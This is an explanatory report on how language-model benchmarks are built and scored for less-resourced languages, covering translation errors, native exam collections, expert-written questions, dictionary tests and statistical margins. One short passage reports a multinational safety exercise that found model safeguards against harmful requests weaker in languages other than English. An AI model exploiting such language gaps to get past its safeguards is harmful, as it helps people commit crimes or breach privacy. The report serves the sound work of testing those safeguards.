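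This comparison probably exaggerates the role of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The culturally specific set is smaller, so chance affects its ranking more. Humanities questions also make up 56% of that set, compared with 10% of the neutral one, so a model that is good at philosophy and poor at physics would move up for that reason alone. Some models changed rank in English too, where no translation was involved.

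A smaller version of the collection, Global MMLU Lite, offers a somewhat better comparison. It has 200 culturally specific and 200 neutral questions per language, all translated or edited by people. On the full collection, models scored higher on the culturally specific questions than on the neutral ones, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the models' strength in the humanities. On the Lite version, they scored lower on the culturally specific questions, and their ranks still shifted more on those questions, especially in low-resource languages. Culture therefore seems to affect rankings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is much firmer that more than a quarter of a widely used knowledge test mostly measures familiarity with the West, whatever language the questions are in.

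### How much human checking matters

The amount of human work on Global MMLU's translations varies by language. Ten languages use OpenAI's professional translations. Paid editors worked on Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and community contributors worked on another 11 languages. The other 16, including Filipino, Hausa and Somali, use raw Google Translate output, so the Filipino items that FilBench takes from Global MMLU are probably unedited.

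Even in the edited languages, people changed only a small part of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. Paid editors changed an average of 789 questions per language, and community contributors changed an average of 362. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to join the community group.

Etori and colleagues tested how much unedited machine translation distorts scores in Latvian, which has about 1.75 million speakers. They picked 112 MMLU questions at random, translated them with a free online service, and had a fluent speaker correct the result. Six models answered both versions, averaging 71.3% on the unedited questions and 74.3% on the edited ones, compared with 83.6% in English. The 3-point difference between the Latvian versions was not statistically significant, and Etori and colleagues suggest that machine translation may be sufficient for comparing models in languages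 with established digital resources.

The test is too small to show that editing makes little difference. The three-point gain is about three of the 112 questions per model, and for a model scoring 74%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Pooling the six models helps less than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions. A test this size could easily show a 3-point gain even if the true effect were zero or 6 points. The individual results do suggest a real effect, since five of the six models did better on the edited version and the sixth did worse by a single question.

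The study does support the narrower claim that the six models rank in the same order on both versions, from o1-preview at the top to Mistral Large 2 at the bottom. But their scores on the edited version ranged from 84.8% down to 57.1%, and only a very bad translation would change a ranking that spread out.

Etori and colleagues could not run the same experiment in Giriama, which about 700,000 people speak, because translation systems kept misidentifying it as Swahili. A native speaker translated all 112 questions instead. The models averaged 47.6%, and the best, o1-preview, scored 64.3%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But software tends to translate worst into the languages that models handle worst, so it is least useful for the languages that have the fewest tests.

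Bad translations do not always lower scores. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culturally specific questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human version in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine version in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles what they were trained on. Another possible reason is that translation software often follows English wording closely, which suits a model trained mostly on English. Either way, a machine-translated test would make these models look better at Yoruba than they are.

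#### Errors in Icelandic tests

The Icelandic review best shows how common bad items are. Three of its authors, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read random samples from 12 tests and rated each item as valid, flawed (for example, with spelling or grammar errors), or severely flawed (with a wrong answer or clearly machine-translated text).

Reviewers marked none of the 250 items they sampled from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, as valid. In machine-translated MMLU, under 10% of items were valid. People had translated WinoGrande, another reasoning test, into Icelandic and adapted it to Iceland, and the reviewers found no severely flawed items in that version.

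Translation procedure matters even when the software is the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions of the science test. In the version by Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, 55% of the sampled items were valid and 7% were severely flawed. In the version by EuroEval, a European benchmarking project, 20% were valid and 37% were severely flawed.

Some teams avoid translation by having a language model write the questions directly in the target language. *SUVACH* (Narayanan, KP and Nouphal, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write more than 100,000 Hindi questions about Wikipedia passages, and had the model check its own questions. This method can produce many invalid questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one of the Icelandic tests from Wikipedia articles, and fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. One item gives an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and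 asks for the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions. GPT-4o wrote the questions for another of the tests, but people then verified and corrected them. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that test much better, though not free of errors.

Their figures have several weaknesses. The reviewers could often tell which tests were machine-made and may have judged those more harshly. They agreed only weakly on HellaSwag, MMLU and EuroEval's science test, and the MMLU sample had only 28 items. Clumsy translations counted as severely flawed even if a model could still understand them and answer correctly. The review did not measure how the errors affect scores or rankings, and EuroEval's leaderboard does not publish results for its worst tests. The examples show that some items have wrong answers, but no one has counted how many of the flawed items do.

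#### Corrected and uncorrected tests in Slovene

Results from Slovenia suggest that correcting a translated test can change which models score highest. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) compared four models specialized for Slovene with six general or multilingual ones. They used nine English tests that other groups had machine-translated, some with DeepL and others with Google's service and then a revision by GPT-4o. Native speakers then corrected four of the nine. The table gives the best score in each group of models, in percent.

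| Test | Native speakers corrected it | Best Slovene-specialized model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | Yes | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | Yes | 54.4 | 51.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | Yes | 40.8 | 38.8 |
| Winogrande (reasoning) | Yes | 72.1 | 69.2 |
| HellaSwag (reasoning) | No | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| PIQA (practical reasoning) | No | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| BoolQ (reading) | No | 86.2 | 86.3 |
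| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | No | 68.9 | 80.1 |

A Slovene-specialized model came first on all four corrected tests and on two of the five uncorrected ones. Vreš and colleagues take this as a reason to correct the other tests. One plausible explanation is that clumsy translations hide the advantage of a model that knows good Slovene, while a model that relies on English can still guess the English original. The higher scores on machine-translated Yoruba would also fit this explanation.

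The comparison is not controlled, however, because the corrected and uncorrected tests are different tests. The Slovene models lost by the widest margin on mathematics, where knowing more Slovene helps least. Vreš and colleagues suspect that their newest model also did badly on the mathematics and TruthfulQA tests because these put several solved examples in the prompt, and it handles long prompts less well. Isolating the effect of correction would require running the same models on the same test before and after the native speakers' changes, as Etori and colleagues did, but with thousands of questions.

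### Where translation is good enough

Unedited machine translation is probably good enough to rank models roughly in a language that software translates well, such as Spanish or Latvian. It can show that one model is far ahead of another in general knowledge. It can't reliably show whether a new version is 2 points better than the last, or whether a local model beats a multilingual one, because differences of that size could come from the translation.

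For languages like Icelandic and Slovene, software can supply a first draft, but native speakers should read every item before anyone publishes a score, which is affordable if the test is short. Ingimundarson and colleagues cite considerable evidence that small, carefully checked tests are often as good as or better than large automatic ones. A developer would learn more from a few hundred checked questions than from 14,000 that no speaker has read. For Giriama and many other small languages, people have to do the translation from the start, and they should test newer software on a sample before relying on it.

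Translated tests are best for comparing one model across many languages, provided that professionals translate the questions and the content is culturally neutral. Science, mathematics and medicine suit translation well, but history, law and ethics suit it badly because many of the questions assume an American setting. Translated multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what speakers care about. They don't test writing, and they can't show whether a model knows Philippine law, because the English originals have no questions about it.

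## Building a test in the language itself

A test written originally in the language can cover topics that no English exam covers, such as Urdu poetry or the temples of Odisha. It also avoids the translation errors that make a low score hard to interpret. Researchers take questions from local exams, commission them from experts, write them as linguistic exercises, or generate them from dictionaries, depending largely on what already exists. Local exams require schools that teach in the language, so dictionary tests, which require only a word list, cover far more languages but measure much less.

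### Collecting local exams

More than 230 million people speak Urdu, but until recently most broad knowledge tests in the language were translations. Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead built *URDUMMLU* from Pakistani school exams and exam-preparation websites. It has 26,389 four-option questions in 26 subjects, including physics, economics, Urdu literature and Islamic studies.

The team began with PDF files of exam papers for grades 9 to 12. One language model sorted the scanned pages and threw out answer keys, English pages and anything without multiple-choice questions. Another copied out the questions and was told to drop any it could not read rather than fill in missing words. The papers came without answers, so the team paid 17 fluent Urdu speakers to supply them. Two people answered each question and could look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They could also mark a question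 as faulty or say they were unsure. The team kept a question only if both people chose the same answer and neither raised a problem.

Of the 17,565 questions that went through this process, 14,459 remained. The two answers differed on 1,611, at least one person flagged another 1,247 as faulty, and nearly all the other removals were questions someone was unsure about. Removing duplicates left 12,759. The other 13,630 questions in the test came from websites that publish their own answers. The team says annotators verified these answers too, but its record of removals lists none that an annotator disputed, so this half of the test was probably checked less thoroughly.

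A test built this way takes little work for its size, because teachers and exam boards have already written the questions. The team asked annotators to spend 15 to 30 seconds on each question. At that pace, answering each of the 17,565 questions twice takes roughly 150 to 300 hours in total, or 9 to 17 hours per person.

Requiring two matching answers doesn't catch every error, since two people who consult the same web page can copy the same mistake. It also removes some of the most local material. The guidelines told annotators to skip questions that needed specialist knowledge they couldn't quickly find, such as fine points of Islamic law, and to flag "hyper-local" or sectarian questions. Many of those questions would probably be hard for models, so the finished test is likely to be somewhat easier than the exams it was drawn from.

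The team tested 30 models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 90%, and no other model passed 85%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two subject groups when the instructions were in Urdu. The humanities group is mainly Urdu language and literature, and Islamic studies.

| Model | Science and mathematics | Humanities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.8 | 85.5 | 12.3 |
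| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 72.9 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.4 | 67.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96.2 | 58.0 | 38.2 |
| Qalb (specialized for Urdu) | 30.6 | 31.4 | −0.8 |

Eleven of the 30 models lost between 25 and 40 points on the humanities. Literature was the hardest part. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered about 95% of the Islamic studies questions but only about 80% of the literature questions, and most other models did much worse. Qalb, a small model adapted to Urdu, showed no gap because it did little better than guessing on everything. General models of similar size scored higher, so extra training on Urdu did not by itself give a small model broad knowledge.

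Local knowledge may not fully explain the gap. Only 16 of the 5,113 science questions are labeled grade 11 or 12, while the Urdu subjects cover all four grades, so the science questions may be easier. Tabassum and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of difficulty, training data and errors in the answer key. Errors in the answer key may be a particular problem in the subject the test calls psychometrics, which consists of analogies and logical puzzles. No model got more than 60% there. That is strange for models that answer nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, and it may mean that many of the puzzles are faulty.

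Questions written in the language are not necessarily harder than translated ones. Tabassum and colleagues compared nine subjects that their test shares with the Urdu version of MMLU-ProX, a translation of a more difficult successor to MMLU. The five models they ran on both averaged 3 to 8 points higher on the original Urdu questions, and two of them scored more than 25 points higher in mathematics. The translated questions are longer and come from a different curriculum, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of translation. For the strongest models, the Urdu science questions add almost no information. The test is useful mainly for the subjects that an English exam doesn't have.

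Exam questions also tend to be public, so a model may have trained on them and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises a model's score without improving its ability. Almost 42% of the Urdu test comes from one website, Ustad 360, so a model trained on that site would have a large advantage.

#### Greek entrance exams

Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tried to limit this risk by withholding some of the Greek exam questions they collected for *Pass or Fail?*. They gathered 1,766 questions from the entrance exams for Greece's selective public schools and 1,540 from its national university entrance exams. They withheld 64 school questions from 2019 and 222 university questions from 2026, and published the rest. The four models they tested ranked in much the same order on the withheld questions as on the public ones. The 2026 set is the better safeguard because it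 is probably newer than the models' training data. The 2019 exam papers had been on a government website for years, so models may have seen them even though they were left out of the published dataset.

About 70% of the Greek university exam questions require a written answer, a match between two lists or a missing word rather than a multiple-choice response. For questions that depend on a diagram, the team had a language model describe the picture and then checked the description. The team left out the essays from the Greek language exams because they have no official answers, so the tests lack the best evidence of how well a model writes Greek. The solutions for the university exams come from a federation of private tutors rather than the ministry. Testing all four models took about 24 hours of computing on graphics processors and a $20 budget for commercial access, so even a small university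 group can run the tests.

One of the four, KriKri, is a small model made by training Llama 3.1 further on Greek. It scored 59% on the written university questions, against 31% for Llama 3.1. Kyriazi and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that Greek training lets a small model beat much larger ones at the Greek language. KriKri scored 97% on the university exams' closed Greek questions and the larger models scored 87%, but the percentages suggest that there were only 30 such questions, which would make its lead about three answers. On the school exams, which have far more closed questions overall, KriKri scored 56% in Greek and the larger models scored 76% and 68%. One of the three researchers, Prokopidis, also helped develop KriKri.

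### Commissioning experts

Exams cover what schools teach, but much of what people ask chatbots about isn't in a textbook. OpenAI's IndQA, released in November 2025, uses 2,278 questions that experts wrote for the benchmark. They cover 10 areas of knowledge, including food, law, religion, sport and everyday life. The 12 languages include Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI has a commercial reason to start with India, which it describes as ChatGPT's second-largest market. Anthropic has also announced plans for evaluations in Indian languages.

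The company worked with partners to find 261 experts in India, among them journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu screenwriter. Each was a native-level speaker of the relevant language and also knew English. They wrote difficult questions about their own regions and specialties, and supplied each with an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of grading criteria, called a rubric. Other experts reviewed the material, and the writers revised it until everyone approved.

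With a rubric, a benchmark can grade written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. Each criterion describes something an ideal answer should include or avoid and is worth a set number of points. Suppose a question in Odia asks about a temple's architecture, and the rubric gives 5 points for naming the style, 3 for explaining the purpose of the tower and 2 for a correct example from another town. An answer that names the style and gives a correct example but doesn't explain the tower's purpose scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. A language model checks each criterion, so the score depends on how well that model understands Odia as well as on the expert's rubric.

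OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. Many test makers, including the linguists who wrote M-GATE's grammar items, filter this way because a test that models already pass can't measure further progress. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reported the scores from OpenAI's launch chart.

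| Model | IndQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 | 34.9 |

OpenAI warns that the filter could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test maker keeps only the 40 questions that A failed, A scores zero on the new test and B scores about 60%, although the two models are equally good. The real effect is smaller, since models tend to fail the same hard questions and a rubric gives partial credit. Still, GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show which model knows more about India.

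The filter also affects the comparison between OpenAI's models. GPT-4o helped select the questions throughout, while GPT-5 did so only in part, so some of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o may come from the selection. GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest even though it was not among the filtering models. The filter worked against o3, so the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to o3 is better evidence of improvement.

OpenAI also says that IndQA should not be used to rank languages. GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and did worst in Bengali and Telugu, but each language has its own questions, and the Bengali experts may have written harder ones. Each language has only about 190 questions on average, which is too few to judge a model well on one subject in one language. OpenAI plans to use the test to track one family of models over time.

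Commissioning questions takes far more expert labor than collecting exams. IndQA's experts produced fewer than nine questions each on average, while the Urdu team compiled a test more than ten times as large with 17 annotators. But IndQA includes subjects that no exam board covers, and its questions require explanations. A university or language community could use the same method on a smaller scale, with a few hundred questions in one language.

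### Writing language-understanding tasks

A model can answer history questions well and still misread a sentence. Tests of language understanding consist of narrower questions, such as which person a pronoun refers to or whether one sentence follows from another. Linguists usually base them on GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. *BelarusianGLUE* (Aparovich, Harytskaya and colleagues, 2025) is one such set of tests for Belarusian, a language related to Russian and Ukrainian. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%.

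| Task | Where the sentences came from | Items | Test items | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence positive or negative? | Reviews, news, social media | 2,000 | 250 | 99 |
| Is the sentence acceptable Belarusian? | Textbooks, linguistics papers, errors by speakers and software | 3,592 | 800 | 87 |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | A dictionary from 1977–1984 | 6,426 | 400 | 91 |
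| Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | An English test, Belarusian fiction | 970 | 200 | 91 |
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Facts in Wikidata, an open database | 1,800 | 360 | 89 |

The collection has about 15,000 items, but only 2,010 are for final testing. Most of the others are for training a model on the task, and the rest are for adjusting the model. Evaluating a finished chatbot therefore requires only a small part of the collection.

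The pronoun task shows what linguists can contribute beyond translation. In Belarusian, as in Slovene, grammatical gender often reveals which noun a pronoun refers to. The team therefore used software to search Belarusian novels for sentences with a pronoun and at least two earlier nouns that match it in gender and number, so the reader has to rely on meaning. The researchers then edited the results by hand. Some sentences remain close to the published novels, so a model might recognize a passage instead of working out the answer.

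For the word task, the researchers chose words whose different meanings have separate dictionary entries, like the two meanings of "bank", and expanded short dictionary phrases into full sentences. For the acceptability task, they collected faulty sentences and wrote a correct version of most of them. One error, from a weak language model, translates as "She even got a little excited and left", with the verbs in the masculine form. Changing "she" to "he" corrects it. Some errors came from translation software and from recordings that speakers had rejected, so the task includes real mistakes by both people and programs.

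All of this requires trained people. Where the team had to write or label sentences, at least two fluent speakers with graduate degrees in linguistics did the work. The team had reason to distrust the alternative, automatically collected data. When they checked 100 sentence pairs from each of four large Belarusian–English web collections, the share of natural, correct translations ranged from 7% to 41%.

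To measure how well people do, the researchers asked five fluent volunteers to answer 100 questions from each task, 20 per person. With so few answers, the human scores are uncertain by about 6 points either way, except on the first task, where almost everyone agreed. Commercial models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, came close to the human score on that task but were well behind on pronouns. Better models have since replaced them, so the gap doesn't show how well current models handle Belarusian. The tasks also don't test cultural knowledge or writing. Aparovich and colleagues say they may add questions on Belarusian culture that are easy for native speakers and hard for models.

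### Using dictionaries

Most languages have neither a national exam nor a team of linguists with time to write thousands of sentences, but many have a dictionary. Chang and Bafna built ChiKhaPo, a word-translation test, by combining three dictionary collections, without writing any questions themselves. They kept the 2,746 languages with at least 100 entries. Most of the entries come from PanLex, a very large collection that contains many errors.

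The scoring rules have to be lenient because a correct answer may not match the dictionary exactly. If the Malay word is *ujan* and the dictionary gives "rain", a model that answers with another form of the word, or with "rain" inside a longer reply, also gets the point. For translation into English, the rules accept synonyms from an English word database. Most other languages have no such database, so a model that gives a correct Basque synonym can lose the point. This probably makes models look worse at producing a language than at understanding it, although part of that difference is real.

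Coverage shrinks quickly in the harder tasks, which need more than a word list. Putting a word into a sentence requires ordinary text in the language, and only 525 languages had enough. Testing words within translated sentences requires parallel text, which only 211 had. Where both kinds of data exist, Chang and Bafna compared word scores with a standard measure of sentence translation. The correlations were 0.87 for translation into English and 0.77 for translation out of it. They suggest using word translation as a substitute where no sentence test exists. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the best-documented languages. The substitute is most useful in the other 2,500, where no one can yet check it.

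Dictionary tests have other limits. The dictionaries don't separate a word's meanings, so a model can give the right translation for the sentence and still fail because the dictionary lists a different one. Some languages have only a few hundred entries. In the short version of the test that Chang and Bafna ran, each language had at most 300 words for the main task, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points for a model that gets half of them right. A model can also know many words of a language without being able to put a sentence together.

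#### A Tigrinya word list

A dictionary can support more detailed questions if experts add grammatical information. In *LLM Probe*, Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026) did this for Tigrinya, which 9 to 10 million people speak in Eritrea and the Tigray region of Ethiopia. They converted the page images of a PDF Tigrinya–English dictionary into text and corrected the errors by hand. Native-speaking experts added entries from printed dictionaries, teaching materials and glossaries written by community members. Linguists then marked each of the 7,234 Tigrinya–English pairs with its part of speech and features such as gender and number. Two linguists working separately on a sample of 500 pairs agreed on 91% to 96% of the labels, depending on the feature, and a senior linguist settled the rest.

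The word list looks more useful than the first results from it. One task asks models to match English words with their Tigrinya equivalents, and each of the eight small models scored either 100% or under 1%. Real knowledge of vocabulary would produce a spread of scores. The prompt contains both the English and the Tigrinya phrase, and most entries are one word long, so a model can usually answer by copying the two words in the required format. The task probably measures whether a model follows instructions. The paper's plan assigns only two or three models to each task, but its results list scores for all eight on every task. Teklehaymanot and colleagues tested no commercial models, and a developer would have to run the tests on those models before drawing any conclusion about Tigrinya in current chatbots.

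Translation from English also creates ambiguity. The list gives two Tigrinya words for "applauder", one for a man and one for a woman, and the English word doesn't show which is meant. A fair test has to accept either word or state the gender in the question.

### Tests of safe behavior

Few tests in non-dominant languages check whether a model refuses to help with a crime or protects private information. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise to examine this with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They gave two publicly downloadable models translated requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and both software and people graded the replies. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though the difference varied by language and type of harm. The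 software's grades did not always match the human ones. The participants recommended adapting translated requests to local circumstances and giving human reviewers clearer instructions.

### Who decides what counts as the language

Every answer key treats some form of the language as correct, and in an exam-based test, a ministry or exam board has already chosen that form. The Urdu test follows the Pakistani curriculum and leaves out Indian Urdu, dialects, and the mixing of Urdu with English. A model could do well on it and still serve an Urdu speaker in Lucknow or Hyderabad poorly. OpenAI, by contrast, included separate Hinglish questions alongside its Hindi ones, because so many people mix Hindi and English in conversation.

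Belarusian has two codified standards, an official spelling and a classical one that goes back to a 1918 grammar, and some people write it in Latin letters. In the sentiment task, Aparovich and colleagues kept roughly the mixture found in real texts, with most sentences in the official spelling and less than 10% in the classical one. They suspect that the two standards explain why their volunteers agreed least with the answer key on the acceptability task, though with 100 answers the difference could be due to chance. If they are right, a model might lose points for following a different standard from the answer key.

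*BelarusianGLUE: Analyzing Performance of Open-weight Models*, a later study of publicly downloadable models, found that Latin script lowered their scores, while classical spelling made little difference. But models still struggle to convert official spelling into classical, according to Poritski, Volchek and colleagues in *Tracking the evolution of LLM capabilities for Belarusian with OpenAI Evals*.

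Most city dwellers in Belarus speak neither standard. In one survey that Aparovich and colleagues cite, 4% of urban respondents said they mainly used standard Belarusian, and 41% reported a mixture of Belarusian and Russian. Schools, books and official documents use the standard language, so a test in it is still worth having. But developers can't use such a test to find out whether a chatbot understands the mixed speech that many people use every day.

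Tests built from dictionaries reflect the dictionary makers' decisions, which are sometimes decades old. Aparovich and colleagues chose a Soviet-era dictionary over a newer one because it covers more words and gives examples of their use. Teklehaymanot and colleagues merged spelling variants in their Tigrinya list and plan to add dialects and informal speech later. Until they do, a model may lose points for a form that is normal on one side of the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia. A team should at least state which variety its test covers and have speakers from more than one region review the answer key.

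### Pay, consent and ownership

Projects differ widely in how they treat the people who do the work. In a survey run by the people who paid them, all 17 Urdu annotators agreed that their pay was fair, but the paper doesn't state the amount. The Belarusian team relied on unpaid volunteers for its human scores because it could find few paid online workers fluent in the language. OpenAI thanks its 261 experts and describes several of them, but its announcement doesn't mention what they earned or whether they have any rights over their questions.

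People whose words end up in a test may not know about it. The Belarusian sentiment task includes posts from the messaging app Telegram and the social network Mastodon. The researchers removed usernames from the Mastodon posts, but the paper does not describe asking anyone's permission. Using the dataset may also be legally dangerous in Belarus, where courts have classified so many sources as "extremist materials" that the researchers cannot guarantee it is safe. This could deter the speakers the dataset is meant to serve.

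Copyright limits what a team can publish. Aparovich and colleagues borrowed no more than one sentence at a time from any protected work, and they believe this allows them to release their data under an open license. That limit suits short language exercises but would prevent a reading test built on modern fiction. The Greek exam questions still belong to the ministry and the other bodies that produced them, so Kyriazi and colleagues rely on European copyright exceptions for scientific research and limit their own use to non-commercial work. A company might need permission to use the questions to improve a product, which is an obstacle for a benchmark meant to influence companies. The Urdu team describes its sources as publicly available, but its ethics statement does not mention permission from the websites it used.

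Copyright law doesn't fully settle how community glossaries should be used. The people who compiled the Tigrinya glossaries may be glad to see them in a test, or they may object to a company training a commercial model on them. Once a team releases the data openly, it can't take back downloaded copies. Contributors therefore need to agree on the permitted uses and any payment or credit before the release.

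## Scoring answers and comparing models

Benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by counting correct answers. Written answers need a grader, which in many recent tests is another language model. Readers use the scores to compare models that may differ by a point or two, and a test often can't measure differences that small.

### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Suppose a model would get 80% of all the possible questions right. It might score 77% on one set and 84% on another, because the second set happened to include more questions it could answer. Statisticians express the likely size of this sampling error as a margin:

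margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. With the factor 1.96, the true figure lies within the margin in about 95% of such tests. For a score of 80%, the margin is about 7 points either way on a test with 112 questions, like the Latvian experiment, and about half a point on one with 26,389, like the Urdu exam collection. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions because n is under a square root. At the same score, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,500 questions.

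Adding questions doesn't fix a faulty answer key or a bad translation, either of which can bias the score however long the test is. The formula also assumes that each answer is separate evidence. But a model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it, and repeated answers to the same question are related in the same way. Standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results. Published error estimates are therefore often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%.

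#### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take different tests, both scores have sampling error, and the margin on the difference between them is about 1.4 times the margin on either one. On a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a gap of 2 points is often within that margin. If both models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question, which usually gives a much more precise estimate of the difference.

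Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A gets 400 right (80%) while B gets 415 (83%). If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 5 points, so B's 3-point lead could easily be luck. Now suppose the models were both right or both wrong on 465 of the questions. Those questions give no reason to prefer either model. On the other 35, B was right 25 times and A 10 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so B is probably better. But if exactly one model had been right on 115 questions, B on 65 and A on 50, the same 3-point lead would be weak evidence.

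Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a score difference must be on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, before it is unlikely to be chance. For models that solve about half the problems, the threshold is 11 points when comparing their separate scores, 8 when comparing them problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 when each model attempts every problem several times and the results are averaged. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends analyzing differences question by question. Readers can't do this with only the two average scores, so test makers should publish each model's result on every question, or at least the margin of error on the difference.

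Comparing more models makes it more likely that at least one apparent difference is a false alarm. Six models form 15 pairs. If the models were all equally good and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis pairs the answers by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

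Such a correction can change a conclusion. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) tested whether adding solved examples to the prompt helped three small models label 100 articles as news or analysis. The articles were in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. With instructions in English and eight examples, one model's accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. Taken alone, a gain that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But this was one of 18 comparisons, and after correction the figure was 27%, so the gain may well have been luck.

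#### Variation between runs

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Wang found that when models are compared question by question, this variation adds more uncertainty on most tests than the choice of questions does. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running the test several times, which a small team can easily do if the test is short.

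Scores can also jump while a developer is training a model. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) describes small models whose developers tested successive saved versions on 100 practical-reasoning questions per language. From one version to the next, scores moved by up to 16 points in Igbo, 10 in Yoruba and 6 in Amharic, while German scores typically moved by about 1 point. The questions were the same each time, so sampling error can't explain the jumps. The models were probably close to guessing on many questions, so small changes in their parameters flipped the answers. A developer who kept whichever version scored best in Igbo would mostly be choosing by luck.

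### M-GATE's design

M-GATE combines two tasks that need different kinds of scoring. RWS, a translation and localization company, built it to test command of a language separately from general knowledge. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models from 13 developers between March and July 2026. Many models can answer with or without written-out reasoning, so the team tested some models in more than one mode, for a total of 82 configurations. The public version covered 70 models at its launch, according to tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?*

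The 30 languages use 13 writing systems and belong to 14 families, apart from Basque, which has no known relatives. The team required each language to have a settled written standard and an authority, such as an academy, that defines correct usage. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. Arabic qualified because Modern Standard Arabic has codified rules, even though everyday speech differs from it. The requirement makes the answer key easier to defend, but it excludes languages whose speakers disagree about the standard, including some with many speakers.

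In one task, models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and in the other they translate. The team reports the two scores separately because they often differ. OpenAI's GPT-5 models are among the best at translation but weak on grammar, while Mistral's models are among the weakest at translation but in the upper half on grammar.

### Measuring grammar

For each language, three linguists wrote sentences intended to fool language models. Half contained a grammatical error, and the other half were correct but might look wrong. For example, a Finnish sentence meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand" incorrectly uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*. The English sentence "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would" is awkward but correct.

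While the linguists worked, a web application ran each sentence through five models, none of them a company's flagship, and showed which had misjudged it. A sentence qualified only if at least two models misjudged it. The other two linguists then reviewed it and removed it if either objected. RWS paid only for sentences that the models misjudged, which gave the linguists a reason to submit doubtful ones, and the reviewers removed about one in six. The team then chose the hardest 50 sentences of each type, with small adjustments to make the two types similar in length.

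The tester gives a model one sentence at a time and asks, in English, whether it has any grammar or spelling issues. The model must answer yes or no. There are four possible outcomes. The model can flag a sentence that has an error (a true positive, TP) or miss the error (a false negative, FN). It can accept a correct sentence (a true negative, TN) or wrongly flag it (a false positive, FP). The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, combines the four counts:

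MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

A coefficient of 1 means that every answer is right, 0 means the model does no better than chance, and −1 means that every answer is wrong. If a model flags 36 of the 50 sentences with errors and wrongly flags 21 of the 50 correct ones, then TP is 36, FN is 14, FP is 21 and TN is 29. The model got 65 of 100 sentences right, so its accuracy is 65%. The top of the formula is 36 × 29 − 21 × 14 = 750. The bottom is the square root of 57 × 50 × 50 × 43, or about 2,475. The coefficient is 750 / 2,475, or about 0.30.

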